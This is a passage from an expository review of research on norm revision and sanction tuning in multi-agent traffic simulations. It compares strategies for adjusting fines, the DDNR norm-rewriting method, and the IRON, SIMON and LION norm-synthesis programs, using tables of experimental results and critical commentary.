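| 0.30 | 6 | 14% | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 15 | 6% | 15% | 8% | 3% |

Only stateBased at the lowest threshold did better than blind drawing. In the hardest setting, where 3 of 84 configurations were acceptable, the supervisor's two strategies explored 1.5 to 2 times as much of the list as blind drawing did. They averaged 38 and 49 steps, compared with 20 for blind drawing.

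The study's list of configurations suggests a reason. The supervisor revises the norms in one context at a time, but the three acceptable configurations, which the group added to the original 81, each differ from every one of the 81 in at least two contexts. If the program followed the published procedure, the supervisor could get from the 81 to an acceptable configuration only through a random draw, and the suggestions it followed before that draw could not lead it to one.

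This setting is therefore a poor test of the suggestions, but it does expose a weakness of the method, since a real city might also need changes in two contexts together, for instance when a daytime jam lasts into the night. The group drew a similar lesson from its 2018 results and proposed that the supervisor explore more widely when it does not find an acceptable configuration quickly.

### Quality and stability during the search

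The 2019 city study also examined what happens during the search. All the searches ended at configurations of about the same quality, which is unsurprising because they share a stopping rule. At the strictest threshold, the final configuration met the objectives 49% of the time, regardless of strategy.

The configurations that the strategies tried before stopping were also about equally bad. Their average success rate was 17% for stateBased, 18% for pureBN, and 16% or 17% for the uninformed searches. The group still reports higher quality for its own strategies because one of its measures keeps counting the final configuration after a search has ended. On that measure, taken from the first step until the slowest search finished, stateBased averaged 36%, pureBN 32%, and the uninformed searches between 22% and 26%. The measure is reasonable, since drivers would benefit from reaching a better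 configuration sooner. But the advantage in this setting came mostly from finishing earlier, and blind drawing would have finished even earlier.

Stability is measured by the number of individual requirements that the supervisor changes before it stops. At the strictest threshold, stateBased made 98 changes on average and pureBN 169, while the uninformed searches made between 262 and 301. At the loosest threshold, stateBased made 9, pureBN 24, and the uninformed searches between 54 and 86. Blind drawing would probably make many changes, because it jumps to configurations that have little in common with the current one. A council whose drivers have to learn each new rule might accept a slower search in return for fewer changes.

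A strategy that makes few changes in total can still make many at once. At the loosest threshold, stateBased changed 4.6 requirements per step, more than any other strategy. The group points out that people would struggle to adapt if a council changed the speed limits on all its streets at the same time.

### Errors in the monitor

To test the supervisor with an imperfect monitor, the group swapped "obeyed" and "violated" in 5%, 10% or 20% of the records in the 2019 city data. At the two lower thresholds, the supervisor's choices hardly changed. At the strictest one, with 20% of the records wrong, the share of configurations it explored changed by about one percentage point. The average success rate during the search stayed within 2% of its value with the unaltered records, and the differences appeared only after many steps.

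This is good news for a council with unreliable cameras, though the even spread of the errors may have made the test easier. The group also added no errors to the records of which norms were active, and both strategies begin by comparing active norms with disabled ones. A search that did not use the obedience records at all would also pass the test perfectly. Where the supervisor's suggestions were no better than random choices, making them slightly worse could not do much damage.

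### One norm on the ring road

In the first ring-road study, Dell'Anna and colleagues revised the fine for speeding, with four possible fines in each of four contexts. They simulated 40 cars in light traffic and 100 in heavy traffic, and checked the objectives every 50 simulation steps. The halted-cars objective required fewer than 10% of the cars to be standing still.

The six cases combine two speed limits with three populations of drivers. One population is the even mix of the four driver types. In the "mostly cautious" population, three quarters of the drivers are cautious. In the "mostly defiant" population, which the papers call mostly violating, three quarters would pay up to 2. The table gives the average number of steps for blind drawing, the search among the 10 nearest configurations, and the two strategies that use learned data. The paper does not give the number of acceptable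 configurations for one case.

| Drivers | Speed limit | Acceptable (of 256) | Blind drawing | 10 nearest | Synergy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 3 m/s | 73 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| Even mix | 8 m/s | 17 | 13.3 | 49.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Mostly cautious | 3 m/s | 10 | 22.4 | 28.9 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| Mostly cautious | 8 m/s | 49 | 4.1 | 59.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Mostly defiant | 3 m/s | not stated | – | 28.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
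| Mostly defiant | 8 m/s | 65 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Over all six cases, the sensitivity strategy averaged 4.98 steps and the synergy strategy 14.73. The uninformed searches averaged 31 steps when searching the 10 nearest configurations, 36 when searching the 20 nearest, and 209 when searching all configurations within eight units of fines. The paper reports overall averages of 9.85 steps with learned data and 92.39 without.

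Over the five cases for which the number of acceptable configurations is known, blind drawing would average 9.0 steps, while sensitivity averaged 5.2 and synergy 15.3. So sensitivity has a real but smaller advantage, and synergy is slower than blind drawing. Some of synergy's steps may be returns to earlier configurations, so its disadvantage is less certain than the table suggests.

The uninformed searches did badly because they rely on similar configurations performing similarly. Dell'Anna and colleagues report that similar configurations often performed differently in these experiments.

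Synergy did well when it was clearly better for drivers to obey. With an even mix of drivers and a limit of 8 metres per second, the council needed the highest fine in both contexts with an obstacle, and the fines in the other two contexts hardly mattered. Those two fines can each take four values, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, close to the 17 in the table. Once a supervisor has determined that it should reduce speeding, it can raise the two important fines one after the other, while random drawing needs about four times as many steps because it must draw both highest fines at once.

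With mostly cautious drivers and a limit of 3 metres per second, success required violation rates within a narrow range. Synergy determines only whether violations should increase or decrease, so it can easily overshoot that range. It needed 50 steps, more than twice as many as blind drawing. Sensitivity estimates how large the change should be and needed 14 steps. This was the strongest evidence in the 2019 study for calculating the size of the change, and the group extended the idea to several norms in 2020.

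### Two norms on the ring road

The 2020 study by Dell'Anna and colleagues is the most thorough of the four. It combines the three populations with two speed limits (3 and 8 metres per second) and two minimum gaps (1 and 2 metres), for a total of 12 experiments. Each norm can carry one of four fines in light traffic with an obstacle and one of four in heavy traffic without one, which gives 256 configurations. The group adjusted the acceptance threshold between experiments to vary the difficulty, and between 1.2% and 37.5% of the configurations were acceptable.

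The table lists the experiments from hardest to easiest, with the average number of steps for four of the six strategies.

| Drivers | Limit, gap | Acceptable | Blind drawing | Naive synergy | State-based | Naive sensitivity | n-CPT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly defiant | 8 m/s, 2 m | 3 | 63.3 | 20.6 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 12.2 |
| Mostly cautious | 8 m/s, 1 m | 4 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 8.0 |
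| Even mix | 8 m/s, 1 m | 6 | 35.7 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 16.5 | 12.4 |
| Even mix | 8 m/s, 2 m | 8 | 27.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| Mostly cautious | 8 m/s, 2 m | 17 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Mostly defiant | 8 m/s, 1 m | 18 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Mostly defiant | 3 m/s, 1 m | 24 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Even mix | 3 m/s, 2 m | 48 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Mostly cautious | 3 m/s, 2 m | 60 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
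| Mostly cautious | 3 m/s, 1 m | 72 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Even mix | 3 m/s, 1 m | 84 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Mostly defiant | 3 m/s, 2 m | 96 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| **Average** | | | 18.8 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 11.5 | 6.2 |

The other two strategies, combined synergy and Synergy+MLE, averaged 9.3 and 9.2 steps. Neither was ever the sole fastest, but they tied for first in the experiments with 72 and 84 acceptable configurations.

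All six strategies beat blind drawing on average and in almost every experiment, unlike the strategies in the city. The exceptions are small, and all are in easy experiments. Revisiting configurations does not seem to affect these step counts. Naive sensitivity took 52 steps in the hardest experiment, which is 20% of the 256 configurations and matches the explored share reported in the paper.

However, the paper's comparison with random search is wrong. It says that a random search would explore on average 98.8% of the configurations in the hardest experiment (DVN82) and 62.5% in the easiest (DVN32), and Dell'Anna repeats these figures in the 2021 thesis. These percentages are the shares of unacceptable configurations, 253 and 160 out of 256. A random search would try all of them before finding an acceptable one only in the worst case. On average, it would explore about 25% and 1% of the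 configurations.

After the correction, n-CPT sensitivity is about five times as fast as blind drawing in the hardest experiment, whereas the paper's figures suggest a factor of about 20. In the easiest experiment, the best strategy saves about half a revision. It could not have saved much more, because 160 of the 256 starting points are unacceptable and each needs at least one revision, so no method can average fewer than about 0.63 revisions.

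### When exact amounts matter

n-CPT sensitivity has the lowest overall average, but it owes this to the two hardest experiments. Over the other ten, it averaged 5.4 steps and was the slowest of the six strategies, while naive synergy averaged 3.6 and was the fastest. Counting by experiment, n-CPT came first in three and last in six.

Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute its success in the hardest cases to its precision. When only 3 or 4 of 256 configurations work, the council needs a particular combination of violation rates, and it helps to know how far each rate should move. A strategy that gives only the direction of change can easily overshoot.

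Naive sensitivity also calculates how much to change each norm, yet it was the slowest strategy in both of these experiments. Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute this to calculating each norm's change separately but applying all the changes together, so each calculation ignores the effect of the others.

The rarity of acceptable configurations does not alone decide which strategy is better. In the experiment with an even mix of drivers, a limit of 8 metres per second and a gap of 1 metre, only 6 configurations were acceptable, but naive synergy needed 5.5 steps and n-CPT 12.4. According to the paper, the speed limit worked in this experiment only if every driver obeyed it in both contexts. Naive synergy suits this case because it keeps pushing violations down. n-CPT aims for a change just large enough to reach the threshold, so it probably stopped short several times when its estimates were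 slightly off. Calculating how much to change therefore helps when the right violation rate is somewhere in the middle, but can hinder when the right rate is zero.

The averages also don't show that naive synergy was usually as quick as n-CPT in the hardest experiment. Half of its searches finished within 8 steps, and half of n-CPT's within 9. But some naive synergy searches were much longer, up to 218 steps, and these raised its average to 20.6.

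n-CPT is more predictable. In 11 of the 12 experiments, none of its searches took more than 19 steps. With mostly cautious drivers and 4 acceptable configurations, its longest search took 13, while the longest searches with the other strategies took between 104 and 216. Blind drawing would need more than 13 steps about 80% of the time. The one exception is the hardest experiment, where n-CPT's longest search took 162 steps.

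This suggests that a council that does not know how hard its problem is could start with naive synergy and switch to n-CPT if it has found nothing after ten or so revisions. The paper does not test this policy. The experiments also do not settle whether n-CPT would remain practical in a larger system, since its calculation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Larger systems may also be where n-CPT is most needed, if acceptable configurations become rarer as norms multiply.

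### The cost of trying bad configurations

Counting steps gives every failure the same weight. A configuration that meets the objectives 49% of the time and one that never meets them each add one step, although drivers would much prefer the first. The count also doesn't distinguish failures that delay people from failures that injure them. In the 2018 city simulation, a bad trial could mean long journeys or at least four accidents in a day, and the log would record either as a missed objective.

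Each step also takes time. If the council in the 2019 city study needs 30 days to judge a configuration, the roughly 38 steps that stateBased needs at the strictest threshold take more than three years. During that time the city meets its objectives on about 17% of days, compared with 49% under the final configuration. It therefore misses them on about 360 more days than if it had started with the final configuration.

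Thirty days is also too short. If a configuration succeeds on 35% of days, the success rate over 30 days has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, and the study's thresholds are only 5 points apart. Cutting the standard error to 2.5 points takes about a year of data for each configuration. The council could abandon an obviously bad configuration sooner, but the supervisor waits for its estimates to settle before revising anything.

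The ring road results are more encouraging. Twelve revisions for the hardest problem might be tolerable if each were brief and mild. But the 2020 study did not report how bad the intermediate configurations were, or how much the fines changed from one revision to the next. A strategy that takes 8 small steps through mediocre configurations could be better for drivers than one that takes 4 steps and causes gridlock on the way. A better measure would add up the shortfall in success over every day of the search. The 2019 city study comes closest to this with its measures of quality, but it applied them only to switching norms on and off.

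### Conditions that the simulations hold fixed

The group simulated every configuration on its lists and started every strategy from each of them, so no strategy could look good because of a lucky starting point. The results show that a supervisor can get useful advice from records of obedience, at least when it revises fines on a small artificial road. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

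The test problems are small. The 2020 experiments have two norms, four levels of fines and two contexts. Dell'Anna and colleagues call for a proper evaluation of how the method scales.

The ring-road supervisor also knows the drivers' preferences exactly. The group calculated the violation bounds from the same preference tables that determine how the simulated drivers behave, so the estimate was correct by construction. It tested monitoring errors only in the city simulation, where the supervisor did not use preferences. It is therefore unknown how well the six fine-setting strategies would work with wrong records or wrong estimates of what drivers will pay.

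On the ring road, the group's own strategies had both the learned probabilities and the preferences, and the uninformed searches had neither, so the experiments cannot show how much each kind of information contributes. This matters for a council deciding what to pay for, because traffic data are much easier to obtain than a reliable table of every driver's budget.

The drivers belong to four types and do not change their habits. They cannot learn where the cameras are, agree among themselves to ignore a fine, or move to another road.

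Choosing the thresholds after seeing the results is a reasonable way to create easy and hard problems, but it guarantees that an acceptable configuration exists. A real council would have to choose a threshold first and might pick one that no configuration can reach. It might also pick one that almost any configuration reaches, and then the choice of strategy would hardly matter.

Both ring-road papers describe their experiments as independent, which they say makes the results more general. The experiments differ in which configurations are acceptable, so success in one does not guarantee success in another. But all twelve share a simulator, a road, four types of driver and two objectives, so they are weaker evidence than tests on twelve different systems would be. The standard deviations in the papers measure how much the number of steps varies with the starting point. They do not show whether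 a second run of the traffic simulation would give the same list of acceptable configurations.

The group published the program and data for the 2020 study, so other researchers could check these points. A limited search of work from 2023 to 2026 found no replications of the traffic experiments or extensions of them to larger systems. Later research went in other directions. In 2023, Dell'Anna and colleagues summarized their work on rewriting conditional norms. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) moves enforcement from a central institution to the agents. It proposes a programming language for norms and sanctions and a design for agents that can process them, and applies both to a production automation system.

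## Rewriting the content of norms from behaviour data

A supervisor that can change only the fines will fail if the norm forbids the wrong thing. Suppose a motorway has a speed limit of 120 km/h, but trucks pollute too much when they drive above 90. No fine, however high, will slow them to 90 if they are allowed to drive at 120, so the supervisor has to change what the norm forbids.

Dell'Anna and colleagues (2022) rewrite the content of norms with a method called DDNR (Data-Driven Norm Revision). It needs only records of behaviour labelled good or bad for the system's objectives. Unlike their supervisor for fines, it needs no information about what agents want or will pay.

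### Prohibitions with a start and an end

DDNR revises conditional prohibitions, which consist of a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline. One example forbids a car that enters kilometre 2 of a highway from driving above 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7. In symbols, this is

(km 2 and car, above 70 km/h, km 7)

A car violates this norm if it reaches 80 km/h in kilometre 4, but not if it does so in kilometre 7 or 8, because the norm has lapsed by then. The norm never applies to trucks. Five violations in one journey count the same as one.

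In the highway example, a journey is a list of ten states, one for each kilometre. Each state records the type of vehicle, its top speed in that kilometre and its smallest distance from the vehicle ahead. Facts about speed and position are cumulative, so a car doing 90 km/h also counts as driving above 70, and a car in kilometre 5 also counts as having reached kilometre 2. A program can therefore raise a limit from 70 to 90 by adding a second requirement, since "above 70 and above 90" means the same as "above 90".

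### Scoring a norm as a classifier

A norm divides journeys into those that comply with it and those that violate it. An evaluator, which may be a person or a program, divides the same journeys into good and bad. DDNR scores the norm by how closely the two divisions match. It receives the evaluator's labels but not the reasons for them, so it can revise a norm about speed even if the objectives concern emissions.

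Here are four invented car journeys. The current norm limits speed to 70 km/h from kilometre 2 to kilometre 7. The revised norm raises the limit to 120 km/h and extends it to kilometre 10.

| Journey | Top speed, km 2–6 | Top speed, km 7–9 | Label | Current norm | Revised norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 km/h | 110 km/h | good | complies | complies |
| B | 68 km/h | 140 km/h | bad | complies | violates |
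| C | 90 km/h | 90 km/h | good | violates | complies |
| D | 140 km/h | 140 km/h | bad | violates | violates |

A confusion matrix counts the four possible results. For the current norm, it is

| | Complies | Violates |
|---|---|---|
| Good journeys | 1 (A) | 1 (C) |
| Bad journeys | 1 (B) | 1 (D) |

The norm's accuracy is the share of journeys that it classifies correctly:

accuracy = (good journeys that comply + bad journeys that violate) / all journeys

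The current norm gets A and D right, so its accuracy is 50%. The revised norm gets all four right.

Accuracy gives equal weight to allowing a bad journey and forbidding a good one. Dell'Anna and colleagues illustrate this with six good journeys and six bad ones. One norm classifies nine of the 12 correctly but allows two bad journeys. Another classifies eight correctly and forbids all six bad journeys, but also forbids four good ones. DDNR ranks the first norm higher. A council might prefer the second if a bad journey meant a crash, and the designer can replace accuracy with a measure that gives more weight to bad journeys being allowed.

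### How DDNR rewrites a norm

Finding a norm that perfectly separates good from bad journeys is NP-complete, so DDNR searches for one that does better than the current norm. It first generates candidates by editing the norm's three parts to relax it, strengthen it or alter it in any way, as the designer specifies.

| Part | Edits that relax the norm | Edits that strengthen the norm |
|---|---|---|
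| Condition | start at km 4 instead of km 2 | start at km 1 |
| Forbidden state | forbid speeds above 90 instead of 70 | forbid speeds above 50 |
| Deadline | end at km 5 instead of km 7 | end at km 9 |

DDNR takes the new speeds and positions from the recorded journeys. To relax a norm, it uses journeys that violated the norm, because only those could become legal. It takes new conditions from the states in which the norm came into force, new speeds from the states in which the violation occurred, and new deadlines from the states in between.

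To strengthen a norm, DDNR uses journeys that complied with it. If cars often exceeded 70 km/h in kilometre 1, before the limit applied, DDNR can use those states to propose an earlier start. It can also propose lower speed limits from states in which the norm was in force, and later deadlines from states in which it had lapsed. An alteration can combine strengthening and weakening edits. The revised norm in the four-journey example is an alteration because it raises the limit but applies it for longer.

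DDNR generates candidate norms without using the labels, so many of them are poor. It then uses the labels to calculate each candidate's accuracy and selects the most accurate. The comparison includes the current norm, so accuracy on the recorded journeys cannot fall.

The number of possible edits grows exponentially with the number of facts in the records, so the designer has to restrict it. Dell'Anna and colleagues considered only the eight nearest speeds or positions in their experiments. If the current speed limit is 10 km/h, the highest of the eight might be 24 km/h, so DDNR could not raise the limit to 30 km/h in one revision. Revising the norm several times could overcome this in principle, but brought no further improvement in the experiments.

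Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that DDNR runs in polynomial time if the designer limits the edits, but they do not report how long it took. Revising a single norm should be fast, because an alteration produced 218 candidates on average, and checking them against 1,500 journeys of ten states takes only about 3.3 million steps. Two norms with 218 candidates each would give about 47,500 pairs, and each further norm multiplies the total again. DDNR can therefore test a random sample of combinations rather than all of them.

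### The highway experiment

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR on a simulated 10 km highway where each vehicle was equally likely to be a car or a truck. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norms, and the rest ignored them and drove as fast as they could. A journey was good if the vehicle never emitted more than 100 grams of CO₂ per second and finished in less than 450 seconds, which requires an average speed above 80 km/h. They ran 100 simulations, each with a randomly chosen speed norm and 1,500 journeys, and revised each norm in all three ways.

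| | Original | Relaxed | Strengthened | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 54% | 56% | 75% | 78% |
| Lowest accuracy | 10% | 10% | 48% | 52% |
| Median gain | – | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| Largest gain | – | 16 points | 88 points | 88 points |

The original norms were a weak baseline. On average, 53% of the journeys were good, so a norm that forbade nothing would have scored almost as well as they did. Relaxing the norms helped little because it could change the classification only of journeys that violated them, which were about 7% of the total.

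Selecting the most accurate candidate was essential, because candidates picked at random averaged 51% or 52% accuracy, no better than the original norms. At least half of the strengthened norms were no more accurate than the originals, so the averages depend on a minority of large gains.

Perfect accuracy was often impossible. Emissions depend on acceleration as well as speed, so a speed limit may be unable to separate clean journeys from dirty ones.

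In a further test, the group enforced a speed norm and a distance norm together. Revising each norm separately raised their average accuracy from 50% to 74%, and choosing the two revisions jointly raised a combined score from 47% to 68%. But a bad journey earns full credit in the combined score only if it violates both norms, even though violating one makes it illegal. In their 2021 paper on complexity, Dell'Anna and colleagues used the more natural standard that every bad journey should violate at least one norm and no good journey should violate any. By that standard, accuracy calculated from the published counts is 51% for the original pairs, 74% for the jointly chosen pairs and 80% for the separately chosen ones.

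### Old records and new behaviour

The revised norms did well on new journeys that resembled those used to revise them. When the group revised each norm using 75% of the journeys and tested it on the other 25%, average accuracy on the test journeys rose from 53% to 78%. But all these journeys had taken place under the same original norm.

A harder test used journeys from a simulation without any norms. There the average accuracy rose only from 50% to 59%, and the median from 61% to 62%. A quarter of the revised norms scored 38% or less. (The paper's conclusion gives average gains of about 30% on the original data and 13% on unseen data, but its tables show 24 and 9 percentage points.)

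Dell'Anna and colleagues did not enforce the revised norms on the drivers in either test. They left that to future work, so the experiment does not show whether any revision reduced emissions or travel times.

Revising a norm to increase its accuracy can even change it in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 40 km/h and every vehicle drives at that speed. Each journey takes 15 minutes, so all of them are bad, and the norm's accuracy is 0%. If DDNR lowers the limit to 35 km/h, every recorded journey violates the new norm and the accuracy rises to 100%. Enforcing the new limit would make the journeys slower.

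Dell'Anna and colleagues recognise that records made under a very strict limit would lead DDNR to suggest only stricter norms, even though the designer may need to relax the limit. A similarly strict limit may explain the largest gains in the experiment. For accuracy to rise by 88 points, at least 72% of the journeys must have been bad but legal under the original norm, and the revised norm must have forbidden nearly all of them. A limit that made most journeys too slow would produce such records.

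Even a sensible revision may fail if drivers ignore it or respond in ways not in the records. DDNR does not set fines, so its accuracy score does not measure how many drivers will obey.

One remedy is to collect data under several norms, and under none, so that the records cover more kinds of behaviour. The group also plans to build DDNR into its run-time supervisor. The supervisor's strategies would determine whether to relax, strengthen or alter a norm, DDNR would generate the new version, and the institution would enforce it and collect new data. This would test each revision on drivers' real responses, but drivers would again be subject to the bad revisions.

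DDNR also needs a label for each journey, which is awkward when the objective concerns the whole road. For example, a truck may make the same journey ten times and be in a traffic jam only once. If the evaluator labels only that journey bad, a norm that forbids this behaviour matches one label and conflicts with nine, so DDNR will probably reject it. Dell'Anna and colleagues think DDNR can handle inconsistent labels in this way but have not tested it.

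### Creating norms from collisions

Another approach starts with no norms and creates them when something goes wrong. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) introduces IRON, a program that monitors a road junction and tries to prevent collisions. It gives each new norm to the cars, which may obey or disobey it, and keeps evaluating the norm while they drive.

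IRON represents what a driver sees as three positions (left, front and right), each of which may be empty or contain a car heading in one of four directions. When two cars collide, IRON takes what one of the drivers saw just before the collision and what that driver did, and creates a norm against doing the same thing in the same situation. For instance, the norm might require a car to stop if a car on its left is heading right.

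IRON gives each norm two scores. Effectiveness measures how often obeying the norm avoids a collision, and necessity measures how often violating it leads to one:

effectiveness = safe obediences / (safe obediences + 5 × obediences followed by a collision)

necessity = 2 × harmful violations / (2 × harmful violations + harmless violations)

Morales and colleagues chose the weights of 5 and 2 for their experiments. Suppose cars obey a norm 20 times and collide once, then violate it 10 times and collide three times. The norm's effectiveness is 19/24, or 0.79, and its necessity is 6/13, or 0.46. IRON combines these figures with earlier ones in a running average.

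If either score stays below about 0.2, IRON drops the norm. If both scores stay above about 0.6 for a group of similar norms, IRON replaces the group with one general norm. For example, several norms may require a car to stop for another car on its left, each for a different situation on its right. If all of them work well, IRON can merge them into one norm that applies whatever is on the right. If the general norm later does badly, IRON splits it up and drops the parts that failed.

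IRON learns whether a norm is necessary from cars that disobey it. If every car obeyed, IRON would have no such evidence, so it could neither drop the norm nor merge it with others.

### Results at the junction

Morales and colleagues simulated a crossroads on a 19-by-19 grid, with cars in almost half of the road cells. Each car disobeyed the norms 30% of the time. In all 100 runs, IRON converged on a set of norms that prevented collisions as long as the cars obeyed them.

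In a typical run, the first collision happened at time step 13, and IRON created its last norm at step 3,215. It tried 16 norms and ended with four. The norm to stop for a car coming from the left had an effectiveness of 0.86 and a necessity of 0.90. The norm to stop behind a car directly ahead had a necessity of only 0.33, because drivers who ignored it usually didn't collide. IRON kept it because the threshold for dropping norms was low.

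IRON keeps dropping and restoring such precautionary norms when disobedience is common. It always settled on a set of norms when cars disobeyed up to 50% of the time, settled less often at higher rates, and never settled above 80%.

Morales and colleagues also compared IRON's four norms with traffic lights. Both methods prevented all collisions, but trips took an average of 27 steps with the norms and 46 with the lights, compared with 19 without delays. The lights let only one of the four approaches go at a time, while many real lights let traffic from opposite directions go together, so a better light programme might have narrowed the gap.

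Unlike DDNR, IRON evaluates norms while agents are responding to them, so it can detect and react to different collisions caused by a new norm. But it creates norms only after collisions, so on a real road people would get hurt while it learned. It also assumes that a collision results from what drivers did one step earlier. This would not work for an objective such as low emissions over a whole journey, for which DDNR can use its labels.

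The simulated cars also disobey at a fixed rate, whatever a norm demands, and IRON does not set fines. The experiments therefore do not show whether drivers would accept the norms or what fines would be needed to enforce them.

In *Using IRON to Build Frictionless On-line Communities*, Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues apply IRON to online communities, where the conflicts are friction between users. These communities usually rely on the owner's rules and on human moderators.

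### Fewer norms and fewer restrictions

IRON merges norms only when it has evidence for every member of a group. If it has learned that cars should give way to ambulances and police cars but has no evidence of collisions with fire engines, it will not create a norm to give way to all emergency vehicles. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, address this limitation with a successor, SIMON.

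After learning one norm for giving way to ambulances and another for police cars, SIMON can generalise them into a single norm that also covers fire engines. If giving way to fire engines turns out to be a bad idea, SIMON withdraws the general norm and keeps the specific ones that worked. A more thorough version also looks for specific norms contained in general ones and checks whether it can merge those specific norms.

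Morales and colleagues ran IRON and SIMON 200 times each at the same kind of junction. IRON ended with an average of about 8.8 norms containing 18 conditions. The thorough version of SIMON ended with about 5 norms and 7 conditions, and its norms were about as effective. In its best setting, it took 14% longer than IRON to settle. It was also much more consistent, producing the same set of norms in 141 of the 200 runs, while IRON produced no set more than four times.

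A short list of norms can still be very restrictive, because one general norm may stand for many specific ones. SIMON's most common set has five norms, which stand for 18 specific restrictions. One norm requires cars to give way to the left, and another requires them to give way to the right. When two cars meet at right angles, either norm alone would prevent a collision, so the second restricts drivers without making them safer.

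*Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2015) presents a third program, LION, designed to remove such duplication. LION looks for situations in which two cars can see each other and a different norm applies to each. It records whether the cars collide when both obey, when only the first obeys and when only the second obeys. If one car obeying prevents collisions about as well as both obeying, the norms are substitutes, and LION can drop one. If both cars have to obey, the norms are complements, and LION tries to keep both.

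This distinction resembles the cross term that the Utrecht group uses to revise fines for two norms together. The term is −1 for perfect substitutes, where the system fails only when agents violate both norms, and +1 for perfect complements, where it succeeds only when agents obey both. A supervisor that already estimates the probabilities used to compute this term could also use them to find superfluous norms.

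LION requires at least 20 observations of each kind before it classifies how two norms are related. When it finds that two norms are substitutes, it usually drops the one whose removal would break up fewer general norms. If only one has a complement, it keeps that one.

In 96% of 200 runs, LION's final norms imposed only some of the restrictions in SIMON's most common set and added no new ones. On average, they imposed 21% fewer specific restrictions and were slightly more effective. LION produced about the same number of norms, but they contained 28% more conditions, and it took 28% longer to settle. Drivers therefore gain some freedom but have to follow more complicated rules.

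### Several objectives and changing objectives

DDNR combines all objectives into a single label. In the highway experiment, a journey that was clean but slow got the same label as one that was fast but dirty. A council that wants to know how much travel time it must give up for cleaner air has to keep the two objectives separate.

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) proposes using multi-objective evolutionary algorithms to set the numerical parameters of norms. These algorithms start with a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly vary and combine the better ones. They can produce a range of solutions in which improving one objective means making another worse. For a speed limit, one solution might allow faster journeys and another might produce less pollution, and the council could choose between them.

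Agents also have several objectives, and a norm that helps with one may interfere with another. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) proposes a model in which agents work out how a suggested norm would affect their objectives before deciding whether to adopt it. This gives them more say than they have under IRON, which creates norms without considering what agents want. But agents may reject a norm that the system needs, and the institution would then still have to enforce it. *Run-Time Norms Synthesis in Dynamic Environments with Changing Objectives* (Riad, Ghanadbashi and Golpayegani, 2022) extends this work to objectives that change over time.

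DDNR makes it simple to respond to a new objective, because the evaluator can relabel old journeys. If a government lowers the emissions limit from 100 to 80 grams per second, some journeys change from good to bad, and DDNR can immediately search for a norm that fits the new labels. However, the old journeys do not show how drivers would respond to that norm. Relabelling also requires the right measurements, so the evaluator cannot judge old journeys by noise if nobody recorded it.

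An institution can get stronger guarantees if it can state its objectives formally and has a model of the system. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues study how to create and revise norms to meet an objective written in a logic of what groups of agents can achieve over time. Their norms are small machines with memory, so they can impose different restrictions at different times, for example to make a producer serve two customers in turn.

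Inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples, is a compromise between using models and using data. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe work by Corapi and others that uses it to revise norms until they provably fit examples of desired outcomes. The designer must express those outcomes in the same language as the norms. DDNR avoids that requirement, but it cannot prove that a revised norm will work.

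## Adaptive fines and rules in other institutions

Other groups have studied how institutions can adjust their fines and rules, some long before the Utrecht supervisor of 2018. They worked on road junctions, peer-to-peer networks, business contracts and a model tax system. Some of their institutions search for good settings in a simulator, some reuse settings that worked for a similar population, and one counts how often agents break each rule.

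### Fines and police at a junction

An electronic institution is a program that fixes what agents may do and what happens when they break the rules. *Norm Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions with Multiple Goals* (Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2006) gives such an institution goals of its own and lets it change its fines to reach them. The test case is a crossroads without lights or signs, where ten cars move around a 16-by-16 grid. Two norms tell drivers to give way to a car on their right and, when turning left, to oncoming traffic. Each car starts with 40 licence points and loses some for every violation. A car that runs out of points has to leave, and a new one replaces it. Unlike IRON, which creates norms after collisions, this institution keeps the same two norms and changes only how many points it deducts for breaking them.

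The simulated drivers obeyed a norm 50% of the time, or 70% if the fine was above a threshold. Bou and colleagues tested three populations, with thresholds of 5, 10 and 14 points. The institution had no access to the threshold, so it searched for good fines with a genetic algorithm, simulating the traffic under each candidate pair of fines and breeding new pairs from the best. Each pair's score gave equal weight to avoiding collisions and avoiding offences.

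The algorithm found fines above the threshold for all three populations. For the population with a threshold of 10, it set fines of 15 and 12, which Bou and colleagues compared with fixed fines of 8 for both norms. The learned fines led to fewer collisions and offences, but drivers with a threshold of 10 ignore a fine of 8, so the fixed fines could not have worked.

The search was also easy in most cases. Each fine ranges from 0 to 15, which gives only 256 pairs, and the algorithm could evaluate up to 150 of them. When the threshold is 5, both fines are high enough in 39% of all pairs, so a few random guesses would usually find one. The search is hard only for the population with a threshold of 14, where 15 and 15 is the only pair that produces the better behaviour for both norms.

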